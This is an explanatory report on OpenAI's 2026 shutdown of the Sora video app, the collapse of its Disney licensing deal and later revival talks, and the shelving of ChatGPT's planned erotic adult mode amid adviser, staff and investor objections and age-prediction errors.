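The Journal's main explanation for the closure was computing power. Jin and Toonkel wrote that OpenAI was a few weeks from finishing a model code-named Spud and wanted more compute for the coding and business products that would run on it. They wrote that Sora was using far too many of the company's chips.

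On this account, OpenAI wanted the chips for inference. This is more plausible because Spud's training was nearly over. Axios, citing The Information, reported that initial development was already complete on the day of the announcement. OpenAI also trains its leading models on more expensive hardware, so the chips that ran Sora could probably switch to serving Codex users more easily than to training.

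OpenAI also saved compute by cancelling a training run for a new video model, meant to generate videos inside ChatGPT. The Sora researchers were about to start the run when the company worked out what it would cost. Jin and Toonkel explain that video models are far more expensive to create than language models because they have to interpret whole moving scenes. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* restated this as several cancelled runs, but the Journal's article describes only one.

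The cancelled run may help explain why OpenAI did not leave the existing app open. Industry sources told The Verge that Sora had fallen behind competing video models (Field, 2026, *Why OpenAI killed Sora*). Without a new model, Sora would presumably have fallen further behind while still using chips every day.

OpenAI researchers could see on an internal dashboard how the company divided its chips among teams. The Sora team's share surprised some of them, because video brought in little money and did nothing to improve the language models. A source also told Reuters that other teams had to make do with less.

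Rental prices give a rough estimate of the compute at stake. At just under $2 an hour per GPU, $1 million rents about 21,000 GPUs for a day. If each needs 1.5 kilowatts of power, including cooling, together they would draw about 0.03 gigawatts, less than 2% of the 1.9 gigawatts that Friar gave for OpenAI's compute in 2025. On the same assumptions, the Forbes estimate would have meant more than 300,000 GPUs and about a quarter of the company's compute.

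The 2% figure is a rough estimate, but it seems too small to make researchers stare at a dashboard. The $1 million a day may have covered only running the app, while the dashboard showed all the chips the Sora team had, including those for experiments and training. In that case, cancelling the training run could have saved more compute than closing the app. OpenAI has not published a figure for either.

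Even 2% could be worth taking back, because at the company's average revenue per gigawatt, 0.03 gigawatts would bring in about $300 million a year. By Reyes's total, Sora's users were spending about $4 million a year in the app. The next batch of chips may earn less than the average, but Sora would be the better use of them only if they earned less than one-seventieth of it.

OpenAI gave the same reason. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company was ruthless about putting compute where it would produce the most economic value in the long run, and that this "disciplined focus" let it serve businesses and developers more efficiently. In his note to staff, Altman presented the closure as a sacrifice for the company's larger goals and praised employees for being willing to make "difficult trade-offs". He later said he loved Sora but that "we need to concentrate our compute and our product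 capacity" on a coming generation of automated researchers and companies, as quoted in Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*.

OpenAI closed Sora both because it had better uses for its chips and because the app had flopped, though a company would naturally rather give the first reason. The chip shortage forced OpenAI to choose between products, and Sora was easy to give up because its use had levelled off by the end of 2025. If people had kept coming in the numbers of the first month, Sora would have needed even more chips, but OpenAI would also have had an audience to sell to advertisers.

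Some later accounts put more weight on compute alone than the Journal did. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down Is a Warning*, wrote that the bills and the legal risks did not lead OpenAI to close the app. Jin and Toonkel did not rule out either cause. They reported that executives had begun to look at Sora more critically as the company tightened its spending before a stock listing, and did not like what they saw. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI plot twist*, speculated the day after the announcement that the listing and the legal risks might also have played a part.

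OpenAI released Spud as GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) confirmed. Developers could use it from the next day. OpenAI advertised the model for the same uses it had wanted the chips for. Its *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists writing and debugging code, analysing data, making documents and spreadsheets, and operating software until a task is finished.

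### Deepfakes, copyright and the brand

Some OpenAI employees had concerns about Sora before the app ran short of users. When the company showed it to staff in late September 2025, some thought that a social network designed to hold people's attention would damage OpenAI's brand. Others worried about letting the public make realistic videos, even with restrictions.

The restrictions on copyrighted material were fairly loose at first, and users could make a clip of Homer Simpson dancing in *Riverdance* just by asking. They also made videos of real people. Altman had let anyone use his face and did not seem to mind the results, some of which were violent or disturbing, but other people had not given permission. Martin Luther King Jr. appeared regularly in the app's feed, in videos where he announced that his dream was a new season of the video game Fortnite or a change to Sora's content rules.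 King's estate complained, and OpenAI removed his likeness.

The company also restricted videos of other public figures, including Michael Jackson and the children's television host Fred Rogers, but only after protests from family estates and an actors' union, according to AP. Advocacy groups and academics had warned about deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos of real people, and about sexual or humiliating images made without the subject's consent. Private people who appear in strangers' videos usually lack the lawyers and access to the press that a celebrity's estate has.

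None of this appears to have triggered the closure. The dispute over King's image dated from the app's early months, and OpenAI responded by changing the rules and keeping the app open. In December it signed the agreement with Disney, which would have given Sora licensed characters. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that the Sora team was still posting about new editing tools in the week before the closure. Field reported that one day before the announcement, OpenAI published a post on using Sora safely that promised stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers. OpenAI would have had little reason to publish it if safety were the reason for closing the app. The people working on Sora's safeguards probably did not know that the app was about to close.

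The complaints may still have counted against Sora when executives compared it with other projects. Every restriction takes people to design and enforce, and removes some of the videos that had made the app popular. Jin and Toonkel don't indicate how much this mattered.

Sam Gregory, who directs Witness, a non-profit that works against deceptive AI and deepfakes, was not sorry to see the app go, but was angry that companies seemed to change course for business reasons and not because of the harm they had done. Gregory told The Verge that in six months OpenAI had helped to normalize a world in which people can't tell whether the videos they see are real, whether comedy clips or footage of fighting in Iran. Gregory said the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone."

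The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which tracks how companies treat people's rights, republished parts of Field's article under a headline about the "lack of redress". OpenAI's closing instructions support this criticism. *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* explains how users can save their videos, ask for refunds and spend leftover credits, but it has no procedure for people who appear in someone else's video. OpenAI promises to delete the data connected with each person's use of Sora, but it can't delete copies that users have already posted on other sites.

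### How OpenAI closed Sora

The announcement on 24 March gave no dates. OpenAI later set two:

- On 26 April 2026 it closed the app and the website.
- On 24 September 2026 it was due to end access through the API, six months to the day after the announcement, so that developers had time to move their software to another model.

The app closed three days after the release of GPT-5.5, which fits the Journal's account of why OpenAI wanted the chips. The account fits less well with the API, which let developers keep generating videos on OpenAI's machines for five more months. However, developers paid for each clip, while most of the app's users had paid nothing. Customers could use unspent Sora credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

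The Journal confirmed that OpenAI originally planned to keep selling video features through ChatGPT, but by 24 March it had dropped that plan too. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported the next day that ChatGPT would not support video generation. This reversal is good evidence that compute was a real concern. If people had only been tired of the app, OpenAI could have closed it and offered video to the hundreds of millions of existing ChatGPT users. But that would have required the expensive new model, and a successful launch would have needed many more chips than the app ever did.

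The closure also ended the agreement with Disney, whose planned $1 billion investment never took place.

OpenAI kept the research team. A spokesperson told Engadget that the team would continue "world simulation research to advance robotics", with the aim of helping people with physical tasks. A model that has learned from video how objects behave might help a robot predict what will happen when it pushes a cup, and so choose a better way to pick it up. This had been part of the project's purpose since 2023. Altman described robotics to the staff as a longer-term bet, so it did not fit the new priorities much better than Sora had, but for the time being it needed no chips to serve the public.

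### The plan to revive Sora

In October 2026, less than three weeks after developer access was due to end, The Information reported in *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* that OpenAI was discussing a way to bring the technology back. According to the article, OpenAI had dropped the model as one of its "server-intensive" side projects, while xAI and Google continued with theirs.

The other party was a new company that makes AI video for filmmakers. Its founders were the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa, and Peebles, who had by then left OpenAI. According to the summary of the report in Negi's *OpenAI May Bring Back Sora Through Hollywood Startup for Professional Filmmakers* (2026), the plan was for the start-up to get access to Sora, adapt it and sell software or services to the film industry. OpenAI would receive shares in the start-up. The size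 of the stake was undisclosed, and neither company had commented publicly, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026).

The two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive Sora's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its output. The weights would let the start-up retrain Sora for its own purposes and run it on its own machines; otherwise it would probably depend on OpenAI to run the model. AI companies guard their weights closely because anyone who has them can run the model themselves. 智东西 suggested that OpenAI might make an exception because Peebles had led the project and already knew how Sora worked and how the company had trained it.

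An earlier article, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head*, reported that the start-up also planned to train its own video models and was talking to investors. Starting from Sora could save it much of the time and money that training would take.

The deal would be consistent with the compute explanation if OpenAI handed over the weights and the start-up paid for its own chips. OpenAI would then keep an interest in AI video without giving up any of the capacity it wanted for coding and business products. However, the reports do not say who would provide the chips. If OpenAI had to, it would be taking on again part of the computing load it dropped in the spring.

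Under the plan, the start-up would sell to professional filmmakers, who are far fewer than the people who made free clips of themselves but have budgets for such tools. The plan would not bring back the public app. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a signed deal or a product, and OpenAI's Sora 2 page still carried a notice that Sora was no longer available.

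## The cancelled agreement with Disney

OpenAI also lost its most prominent entertainment partner when it closed Sora. On 11 December 2025, the Walt Disney Company and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement built around the video app. The agreement ended 103 days later, before Disney had paid anything.

### What the companies announced

Disney and OpenAI (2025) published the same announcement, with these main terms:

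- Sora's users could make short videos with more than 200 characters from Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars, and ChatGPT's users could make still images of them.
- Disney would show a selection of the fans' videos on its streaming service, Disney+.
- Disney would buy $1 billion of OpenAI's shares and receive warrants to buy more.
- Disney would become a "major customer", building products on OpenAI's API and giving its employees ChatGPT.

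The licence covered animated, masked and creature characters but no actor's face or voice. Users could have put Darth Vader or a drawn version of Han Solo in a video, but not Harrison Ford.

Both companies had reasons to want the agreement. Sora had launched with a rule that let users borrow characters unless the owner objected. After criticism, OpenAI reversed the rule within days, according to Information Age, and required owners to agree first. Disney's licence would have allowed Sora's users to use famous characters. For Disney, Jin and Toonkel wrote, the agreement was proof that a studio could make a business of licensing its characters for AI. Disney was meanwhile threatening companies that had not asked for permission. At about the time of the announcement, it sent Google a letter accusing the company of infringing Disney's copyrights "on a massive scale".

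The companies expected the first videos in early 2026, but they still had to get board approval and negotiate the "definitive agreements", the binding contracts that would put the terms into effect. Disney warned investors in its announcement that either step might fail.

### Payment in warrants

Five days later, Ghaffary and Buckley reported for Bloomberg in *OpenAI deal to license Disney characters is entirely in stock* that OpenAI would pay for the characters in warrants rather than cash. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price agreed in advance, as Chang and Kuo explained in *OpenAI swaps equity for Disney IP to enhance Sora*.

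Suppose a warrant lets Disney buy one share for $100. If the share is worth $150 when Disney uses the warrant, Disney gains $50. If it is worth $80, Disney has no reason to use the warrant and gets nothing for licensing its characters. Bloomberg's sources said the companies chose this arrangement so that both would profit if Sora succeeded. But the warrants were for shares in OpenAI as a whole, so Disney could have profited even if Sora had failed, as long as the rest of the company grew.

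Neither company disclosed how many warrants Disney would get or at what price, so outsiders cannot tell what the licence was worth. At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation, Disney's $1 billion investment equalled 0.2% of the company. If the warrants had covered another $1 billion of shares at the same valuation, OpenAI would have had to double in value for Disney to gain $1 billion from them. Sherwood News' *OpenAI won’t pay a dime in cash for its 3-year licensing deal* put Disney's licensing revenue at more than $10 billion in its 2025 financial year and called a licence without a cash payment very abnormal for the company.

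Bob Iger, then Disney's chief executive, had described the terms differently. He defended the agreement as respectful "in part because there’s a license fee associated with it" (Fortune, 2025). He may have been counting the warrants as the fee. If so, the two accounts agree, though few listeners would have guessed that the fee consisted of options to buy shares.

Karl Haller, a partner at IBM who advises consumer businesses, thought Disney had been outwitted. "And what does Disney receive for this? Negative $1 billion," he wrote in a post quoted by The Licensing Letter. Haller overstated the loss, because Disney would have received shares for its $1 billion, but his complaint about the missing licence fee was fair.

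### What was under way by March 2026

Iger told investors in February that Sora videos would soon appear on Disney+, which was preparing a feed of vertical clips like TikTok's. The December announcement had also presented Disney's use of ChatGPT across the company as agreed, but Disney was still in talks about it three months later, according to Jin and Toonkel's sources.

The most advanced project was a version of Sora for businesses. OpenAI had begun a pilot in the weeks before the closure, and Disney expected to introduce the tool as early as that spring. Selected Disney executives could have used it for work ranging from marketing campaigns to special effects, with safeguards and without letting OpenAI see the results. Studios need that secrecy because the material might be from an unreleased film.

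OpenAI also intended to license Sora's tools to other Hollywood studios. It spent months in talks with the owners of Universal Pictures and Warner Bros. about what Sora could do for them, and when Altman went to Los Angeles for an Oscars party in March, it was weeks away from being able to license the tools.

### How Disney found out

On the evening of Monday 23 March, people from OpenAI and Disney met to work on a project linked to Sora. Half an hour after the meeting, the Disney team learned that OpenAI was dropping Sora, according to *OpenAI drops AI video tool Sora, startling Disney*, a Reuters article carried by BusinessWorld. "It was a big rug-pull," a person familiar with the matter said. OpenAI announced the decision on Tuesday.

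Jin and Toonkel reported that many Disney executives heard the news less than an hour before the announcement. That fits with Reuters' account if the working team was told on Monday and many of their superiors only on Tuesday. Some of OpenAI's Sora staff didn't find out until Tuesday morning, after Disney's team, so the secrecy wasn't aimed at Disney in particular. But Reuters also reported that OpenAI's executives had been debating Sora's future for some time, and they had let Disney keep planning around it.

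Reuters' sources said the deal had never closed and no money had changed hands. The companies may still have signed a contract, since a deal can be signed without closing. *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, the law firm Hughes Hubbard's summary of comments by one of its lawyers, describes the deal as "never finalized".

Both companies were polite in public. OpenAI told Information Age that it had to prioritize "the highest-value uses" of its compute. It also said the two companies were winding down their partnership, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney said it respected "OpenAI's decision to exit the video generation business" and would keep working with AI companies that respected creators' rights.

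OpenAI withdrew Sora, the product at the centre of the agreement, and the investment ended as a result. This order of events suggests that Disney did not cancel the deal, contrary to headlines such as *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans*.

### What the collapse cost Disney

Josh D'Amaro had succeeded Iger about a week earlier, promising to bring Disney's films, games and parks together for its customers. Bove (2026), in *Disney CEO’s no good, very bad week*, called Disney's plans for AI video "collateral damage in another company’s pivot". Disney's shares fell more than 4% over that week, but not all of the fall can be blamed on Sora's closure. On the day OpenAI announced the closure, the video-game company Epic Games, in which Disney had invested $1.5 billion, said it would lay off 1,000 people. Disney's television network ABC had also just cancelled an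 already filmed season of *The Bachelorette*.

Disney's practical loss was probably small. It kept its billion dollars and its characters, but lost some months of preparation and a plan that some of its own people disliked. Cartoon Brew's *OpenAI Shutters GenAI Video Platform Sora, Derailing Its $1B Disney Partnership* also concluded that the practical loss was probably small, though it called the public collapse "a bad look".

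TheWrap's *RIP Sora* describes their objections and argues that neither company really wanted the deal. Disney has always closely controlled how its characters appear. Its rules for Disney Princess merchandise even kept the princesses from looking at each other, while Sora would have let anyone with the app make videos of them. Filmmakers disliked strangers reusing their creations without consent, and some at Disney feared that the best filmmakers would stop working there. Dana Terrace, who created the Disney series *The Owl House*, told fans, "They’re not paying you to make anything for them, you’re paying them."

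Laura Martin, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, considered the outcome an easy win for D'Amaro because it reduced friction with talent during union negotiations. TheWrap's evidence of unease is convincing, but "neither wanted it" goes too far, partly because it is easier for a company to be glad about losing a deal after the fact. Iger had promoted the plan to investors only weeks before, and a Disney team was working on it the night it ended.

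### A business customer lost in the month of business customers

OpenAI gave up a prospective investor and a large corporate customer within two weeks of Simo telling staff to concentrate on business. That decision seems to conflict with the new strategy.

Disney's planned $1 billion investment was easy to replace. It was less than 1% of what OpenAI raised in March, and OpenAI added $10 billion to that funding round in the same week, according to an article by The Verge republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Disney's money also would not have been income, since OpenAI would have given shares in return. If Sora had kept losing about $1 million a day, it would have lost roughly $1.1 billion over three years, slightly more than Disney was going to invest. Popular characters such as Mickey Mouse might well have increased those losses by attracting more people to make free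 videos.

The best argument that OpenAI's need for computing power outweighed the Disney deal is that chips were harder to replace than money. OpenAI's explanation supports this, as does reporting by the Financial Times, whose sources said the deal never got started because OpenAI changed its strategic direction.

The other reading is that the deal was worth little to OpenAI. The licence would have brought it no payments from Disney and would have required it to issue warrants. The main benefit was to make Sora more attractive, and Sora was losing its audience. Martin thought OpenAI had realized that it could not spend enough to beat Google, which has to win in video because it owns YouTube. The Ankler, a newsletter about Hollywood, concluded that entertainment was too small a market for OpenAI.

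These readings are compatible, and neither is a full explanation without the other. OpenAI needed the chips, and on the known terms the consumer half of the Disney deal would have earned very little from them. If Disney had been paying OpenAI several hundred million dollars a year to run Sora, the app might have survived the shortage.

The end of Sora's business version is harder to explain by low value alone. OpenAI could presumably have charged companies by use, and Simo wanted customers of that kind. Yet OpenAI stopped the business version within weeks of starting the pilot. It may have expected too few buyers, since there are only so many large studios and Sora was already behind its competitors. OpenAI evidently wanted companies that would use its language models for coding and office work, where one model could serve almost any industry, rather than every company willing to pay.

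Compute does less to explain why the rest of the agreement ended. Disney could have kept the licence for still images in ChatGPT, built on the API and bought ChatGPT for its staff without using Sora. According to Reuters, the two sides were discussing other ways to work together or invest in each other. Five days after the announcement, Jin and Toonkel described the relationship as "effectively dormant". Nobody has reported which side lost interest. If it was Disney, the way OpenAI ended the video project drove away a customer for the products it had decided to keep.

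The planned stock listing isn't clearly a reason to drop Disney either. Closing Sora would remove a loss from the accounts OpenAI would have to publish, but a company selling shares to the public would like to name Disney among its investors and customers.

### Disney's other partners

By the end of March, Disney, under D'Amaro, was talking to more than a dozen possible partners about AI tools. It has since found other partners for both jobs it had planned for Sora.

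Disney turned to TikTok for fan videos in August 2026. Participating creators would get material from hundreds of Disney films and series, and Disney would show some of the results in Verts, the vertical feed on Disney+. The companies planned to begin with a trial in the United States. Lang (2026), in *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*, noted that the arrangement resembles the abandoned Sora plan but differs mainly in that creators work with existing Disney material instead of generating new footage from a written prompt. This removes the risk of a generated character, such as Elsa, saying something Disney never approved. Disney and TikTok also don't have to pay for the computing needed to generate each clip.

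Disney chose Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, to provide AI tools for its own staff. In November the two companies announced a multi-year partnership in which Adobe's Firefly Foundry will help develop AI models trained on Disney's characters, settings and visual styles. The researchers who develop Disney's theme parks were already using one of these models to turn hand-drawn sketches into images, according to Manfredi (2026), in *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*.

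Disney is still pursuing AI. In September, D'Amaro hired Karandeep Anand from the chatbot company Character.ai as chief technology officer and told him to make Disney's businesses use common AI systems. Cheng reported in *Josh D’Amaro Is Dragging Disney Into the AI Era, Kicking and Screaming* (2026) that this had already made Anand "a bunch of enemies" among executives attached to their own methods. A company-wide system might have been an opening for ChatGPT, but by early December 2026 there was no sign of a new agreement between Disney and OpenAI.

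## Adult mode: why the erotic chatbot was shelved

Within two days of announcing the end of Sora, OpenAI confirmed that it had also put adult mode on hold, with no release date. Unlike Sora, adult mode had never reached the public, and OpenAI had already missed two target dates for it.

### What Altman promised

Altman announced the plan in a post on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT heavily to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for the many users who had none. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Yet Again*, Altman thought the company could now "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". OpenAI planned to expand its age checks first, then allow erotica for verified adults in December.

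Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* pointed out that Altman did not say how explicit the erotica could be. In March 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson distinguished between smut and pornography. Adults would be able to have sexual conversations with ChatGPT in text, but the chatbot would not make explicit images, audio or video, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

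Altman published the October post without warning OpenAI's staff, hours after the company had introduced a council of outside experts on well-being, according to a Wall Street Journal article summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Many people, including the investor Mark Cuban, criticized the plan that week. Altman answered that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the feature to R-rated films, which American cinemas restrict by age, Fortune (2025) reported.

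### From a delay to a halt

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed adult mode again, without naming a new date. A spokesperson told the reporter Alex Heath that the company wanted to concentrate on "work that is a higher priority for more users right now". Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* lists the priorities as making ChatGPT more intelligent, improving its personality, personalizing it and having it take the initiative more often. The company still intended to release adult mode but said this would take more time.

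Those priorities were mostly improvements to the consumer chatbot, and none was specifically a coding or business tool. The delay was therefore more like Altman's code red in December, which also put the basic chatbot ahead of new features, than the refocus Simo announced to staff shortly afterwards.

The Financial Times reported the halt on 26 March, according to Reuters' Akash Sriram, though The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) dates the report to the evening before, a Wednesday. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that the project was "on hold" and said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* quotes the company as saying there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject.

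OpenAI attributed the early-March delay to its priorities and the halt, about three weeks later, mainly to risk, though the two explanations overlapped. According to The Decoder's account of the Journal's article, OpenAI had said that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay. In late March, it again mentioned wanting to concentrate on productivity tools. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that people inside the company had been debating whether to scrap the feature altogether while OpenAI was publicly only delaying it.

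But waiting for long-term psychological research could delay the feature for years, whereas waiting for engineers would delay it only until they finished other work. The press accounts give no design or deadline for that research, and no result that OpenAI would accept as good enough.

### The advisers' warning

The council OpenAI introduced on the day of Altman's post consisted mainly of academics and clinicians who study mental health, child development and technology. Engadget reported that it had eight members, but OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) names six. The council's role was to advise, and OpenAI wrote that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make."

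In January 2026 the company briefed the council on adult mode, and the members opposed it unanimously. According to the Journal, they objected that people could become emotionally dependent on a chatbot that wrote erotica for them, and that minors would find ways around any barrier OpenAI built. One member warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

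The phrase, which made headlines, expressed the member's concern about what happens when the same chatbot is both a lover and a confidant, not simply disgust at the idea of a sexual chatbot. A person in despair may trust it more than anyone else, and may have fewer people left to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, The Next Web reported. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with the chatbot before he died in April 2025.

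OpenAI had told the council that it planned to go ahead despite the members' concerns, and it did so for two months, so the advisers' objections alone did not stop adult mode. The Journal made those objections public in mid-March, and OpenAI halted the project within about ten days. After the article, a launch would have gone against the publicly reported advice of experts OpenAI had chosen itself, and a lawyer for an injured user would surely have quoted them.

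### What employees objected to

Employees shared some of the council's concerns and raised others. The Journal reported that staff worried about compulsive use, users drifting towards increasingly extreme material, and the chatbot replacing real social and romantic relationships. Some told the Financial Times that they could not see how the feature served OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. A former senior employee said the feature had contributed to his decision to leave. He thought people needed "human connections" and that AI could not replace friends and relatives.

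Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president for product policy, had also opposed adult mode. She warned colleagues that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation were too weak. The company fired her in early January after allegations that she denied, and it says her dismissal had nothing to do with her views on the feature. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* calls the firing "strategic housecleaning", but its evidence is the timing, which doesn't establish a motive.

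OpenAI's engineers found it hard to make the models write sexual content reliably after years of training them to avoid it. When the engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Journal reported that OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while blocking scenes that involved children or a lack of consent.

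In text, a permitted scene and a forbidden one can use nearly the same words and differ only in a character's age or consent, and a user can change either detail halfway through a long conversation. A filter that looks for explicit words would catch both scenes or neither, so the model has to keep track of the whole story. With hundreds of millions of users, even a very rare failure would happen often.

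### What the investors objected to

The Financial Times reported that some investors had questioned why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The Next Web attributes this to two people familiar with the matter. Engadget instead cites two such people for the training problems, so the Financial Times may have relied on the same two for both claims. None of the accounts identifies the investors, gives their number or reports that anyone threatened to withhold money.

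According to Sriram's summary, investors were also uneasy about the wider effects of sexualized AI. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had recently caused a scandal by producing fake nude images of real people, including children. Adult mode would not have made images, but OpenAI couldn't count on the public to notice the difference.

Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, according to the Journal. An expert on dating chatbots argued similarly in O'Brien (2025), *Dating chatbot expert*, that ChatGPT's subscriptions earned little and that erotic content would bring in "quick money". OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. To add 1% to that, or $200 million a year, adult mode would have had to attract about 830,000 new subscribers at $20 a month. That's conceivable for a product with more than 900 million weekly users.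 The extra revenue would have been substantial for a start-up, but it was less than 0.1% of the $280 billion OpenAI was forecast to make in 2030.

The possible losses were much larger. In the week of the halt, OpenAI told investors in a financial document that the lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business. Several American states had passed or proposed laws requiring age checks for adult material. OpenAI was also trying to sell ChatGPT to employers, who would have had to explain the erotic feature to their staff.

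Heise described the investors' criticism and the resistance inside the company as decisive, and The Next Web thought the investors' criticism might have been decisive. The reporting shows that investors complained, but not that their complaint settled the matter. The complaint would have been persuasive even from someone with no money in the company, because adult mode could earn little and cost a lot, and a possible stock listing made it more persuasive.

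### Age prediction and the 12 million minors

Altman's plan depended on telling adults from minors. OpenAI began to introduce software for this, which it calls age prediction, on most consumer accounts in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A model looks at signals from the account, such as how long it has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, how the owner uses it over time and the age the owner has given.
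2. The model estimates whether the account probably belongs to someone under 18.
3. If so, or if the software is not confident, ChatGPT applies extra restrictions, including on sexual and romantic role play.
4. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a minor can get full access back by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside company that verifies ages.

The Journal reported that the software at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the software would have treated about 12 million minors as adults.

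That number rests on several assumptions:

- OpenAI has about 100 million users under 18. It can only estimate this, for the same reason that it can't identify them all.
- The 12% error had not changed by the time of the launch. It came from an early version, and OpenAI said that it was still improving the software.
- Age prediction would have been the only barrier.

The third assumption is the most doubtful. Altman had promised erotica to "verified" adults, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reported that the ChatGPT app's code, where the feature was called "Citron mode", included a planned age check for users over 18. But The Next Web wrote that OpenAI was relying on prediction rather than firm identity checks. If every user had needed to show an identity document or a selfie first, far fewer than 12 million minors would have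 got in, mainly those who borrowed an adult's account or fooled the check. Not every minor with access would have used the feature, either. The 12 million is best understood as the number of minors whom only a second barrier could have kept out.

The Financial Times put the error at more than 10%, which sounds like the same finding. The Next Web took it to mean that the software could misjudge one in ten users of any age. With 900 million users, that would be 90 million people, most of them probably adults restricted by mistake. A 12% error among minors would affect fewer people but be a much more serious problem for an erotic chatbot. OpenAI told both newspapers that its software performed to industry standards, and told the Journal that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

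#### Why OpenAI couldn't simply be stricter

Age-prediction software usually gives each account a score for how likely its owner is to be a minor, and the company chooses a cut-off. Everyone above the cut-off gets the restricted version. A lower cut-off catches more minors, but it also catches more adults who behave like teenagers, for example because they are students or have just opened an account.

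OpenAI has not published the share of adults whom it restricts by mistake. The table therefore uses invented rates, apart from the 12%, for a service with 100 million minors and 800 million adults:

| Cut-off | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12% (12 million) | 5% (40 million) |
| Strict | 3% (3 million) | 20% (160 million) |

In this example, the strict cut-off keeps out 9 million more minors and restricts 120 million more adults. Adults outnumber minors eight to one, so one percentage point of error affects 8 million adults but only 1 million minors. With the strict cut-off, most people in the version for minors would be adults.

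The first kind of error is easier to correct, because an adult in the wrong group has a reason to complain and a way to do it, while a minor with access to adult features is unlikely to report the mistake. This supports the strict cut-off and OpenAI's rule of choosing the safer version when in doubt. But it means asking millions of adults to send a photograph of their face or an identity document to a company they may never have heard of. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were stuck in the version for teenagers within weeks of the launch and resented having to hand over more personal details to get out.

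OpenAI could have avoided most of this trade-off by requiring proof of age only from people who switched on adult mode, so adults who didn't want erotica would have lost nothing. This would have addressed the objection about the 12 million, but not the advisers' other objection, because adults can become dependent on a chatbot too.

### How much was known about emotional reliance

OpenAI's own figures are the most direct evidence on dependence. Thirteen days after Altman's post, the company published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes its work with more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI searched conversations for signs of emotional reliance, which it defined as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. About 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of heightened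 attachment, or about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users.

The estimate is rough. Unhealthy attachment is rare among users, so even a good detector will flag many people who don't have it. OpenAI warned that its numbers might change significantly as its methods improved. Clinicians who judged the model's replies in these sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

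In a survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services, which Fortune cited, nearly one in three adults said they had had at least one intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That's about 200 times OpenAI's rate, but the survey asked whether people had ever had such a relationship with any chatbot and let them decide what counted. OpenAI was looking for signs of harm, in ChatGPT alone, in a single week. There may be many people who are fond of a chatbot and not harmed by it.

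OpenAI had also worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a study, published in March 2025, of how chatbot use affects people. A New York Times article excerpted by the MIT Media Lab described its findings about heavy users as troubling. Based on the study, the company's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. But some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, three employees told the newspaper, and OpenAI didn't act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. It is also hard to separate cause from effect in studies of heavy users, because lonely people may turn to chatbots more often.

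None of this research measured what happens when the conversations are sexual. OpenAI was right in March 2026 that it lacked evidence about this. But it had also lacked that evidence in October 2025, when Altman said the company could safely relax its rules, so the lack of evidence can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind. Between those dates, the council objected, the age-checking software in use let too many minors through, the models proved hard to train, investors saw the scandal over Grok, and Simo told the staff to drop side projects.

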